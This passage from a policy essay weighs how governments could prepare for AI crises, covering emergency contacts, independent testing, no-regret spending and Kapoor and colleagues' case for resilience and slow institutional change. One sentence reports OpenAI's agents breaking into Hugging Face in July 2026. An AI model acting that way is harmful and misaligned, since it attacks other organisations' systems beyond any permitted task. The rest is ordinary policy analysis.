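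Such a report would give European officials the kind of occasion that the 2023 summit gave Britain. But a single report would soon be out of date, so the Commission should also pay a few people to update it and check whether anyone has acted on it.

Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, which limits what European governments can do alone. Even an excellent European law on emergency shutdowns could fail if the computers involved were in the United States. One of the most useful results of a preparedness report might therefore be an agreement on which American official to contact in an emergency.

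Sarma and colleagues propose independent organisations to test AI systems and check influential forecasts. They want these spread across universities, governments and international partnerships, so that the work would continue if one closed. They also describe a common argument that governments should prepare early, because an unprepared government could face a disaster, while one that prepares 20 years too soon has mostly paid for useful experts and tests.

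They acknowledge that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Money spent on remote dangers can't be spent on present ones, and badly designed early rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply. They therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and better monitoring.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also argues for "no regret" investments and says governments must develop plans and tools long before a crisis. A Chatham House study that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that governments built their response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 after each emergency had begun.

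Mengesha and colleagues suggest two cheaper steps: naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. A government should probably do both before it creates a new agency, which would take years to staff. Neither step depends on the pilot's ranking, because someone has to be in charge whichever capabilities matter most.

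### Resilience and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

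Medicine is their main example. AI may help scientists find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make testing faster, for example with more computer simulation, whereas some people conclude from the delay that AI will change little. This question falls outside the crisis-planning method, which covers only emergencies.

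They also argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a government can't rely only on training models to behave well or keeping them away from dangerous people. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for a week is better protected against both an AI-assisted cyberattack and an ordinary power cut.

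British policy partly supports the claim that governments neglect AI. The Cabinet Office reports extensive work on general resilience, including the country's largest ever pandemic exercise. But its report's section on longer-term challenges has one paragraph on AI, which covers jobs, trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes.

Resilience fits well with capability-based planning, because neither requires the government to know which future will arrive. It conflicts with scenarios in which more capable AI transforms society almost by itself, and with signposts that rely on test scores. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If employers also need many years to reorganise, a retraining scheme that started at the five-hour signpost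 would be far too early.

Slow institutions delay some effects of AI more than others. A hospital may need years to change how it treats patients, while a criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no organisation had to adopt them first. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to delay job programmes than to delay cyber defences. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree, since they want more resilience.

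Their view of the pace of change is also a forecast and could be wrong. A government could treat it as a sixth scenario, with very capable AI and slow adoption, the combination missing from the British set. In that world, the retraining scheme would have thousands of empty places, and the government might do more good by spending the money on faster drug trials.
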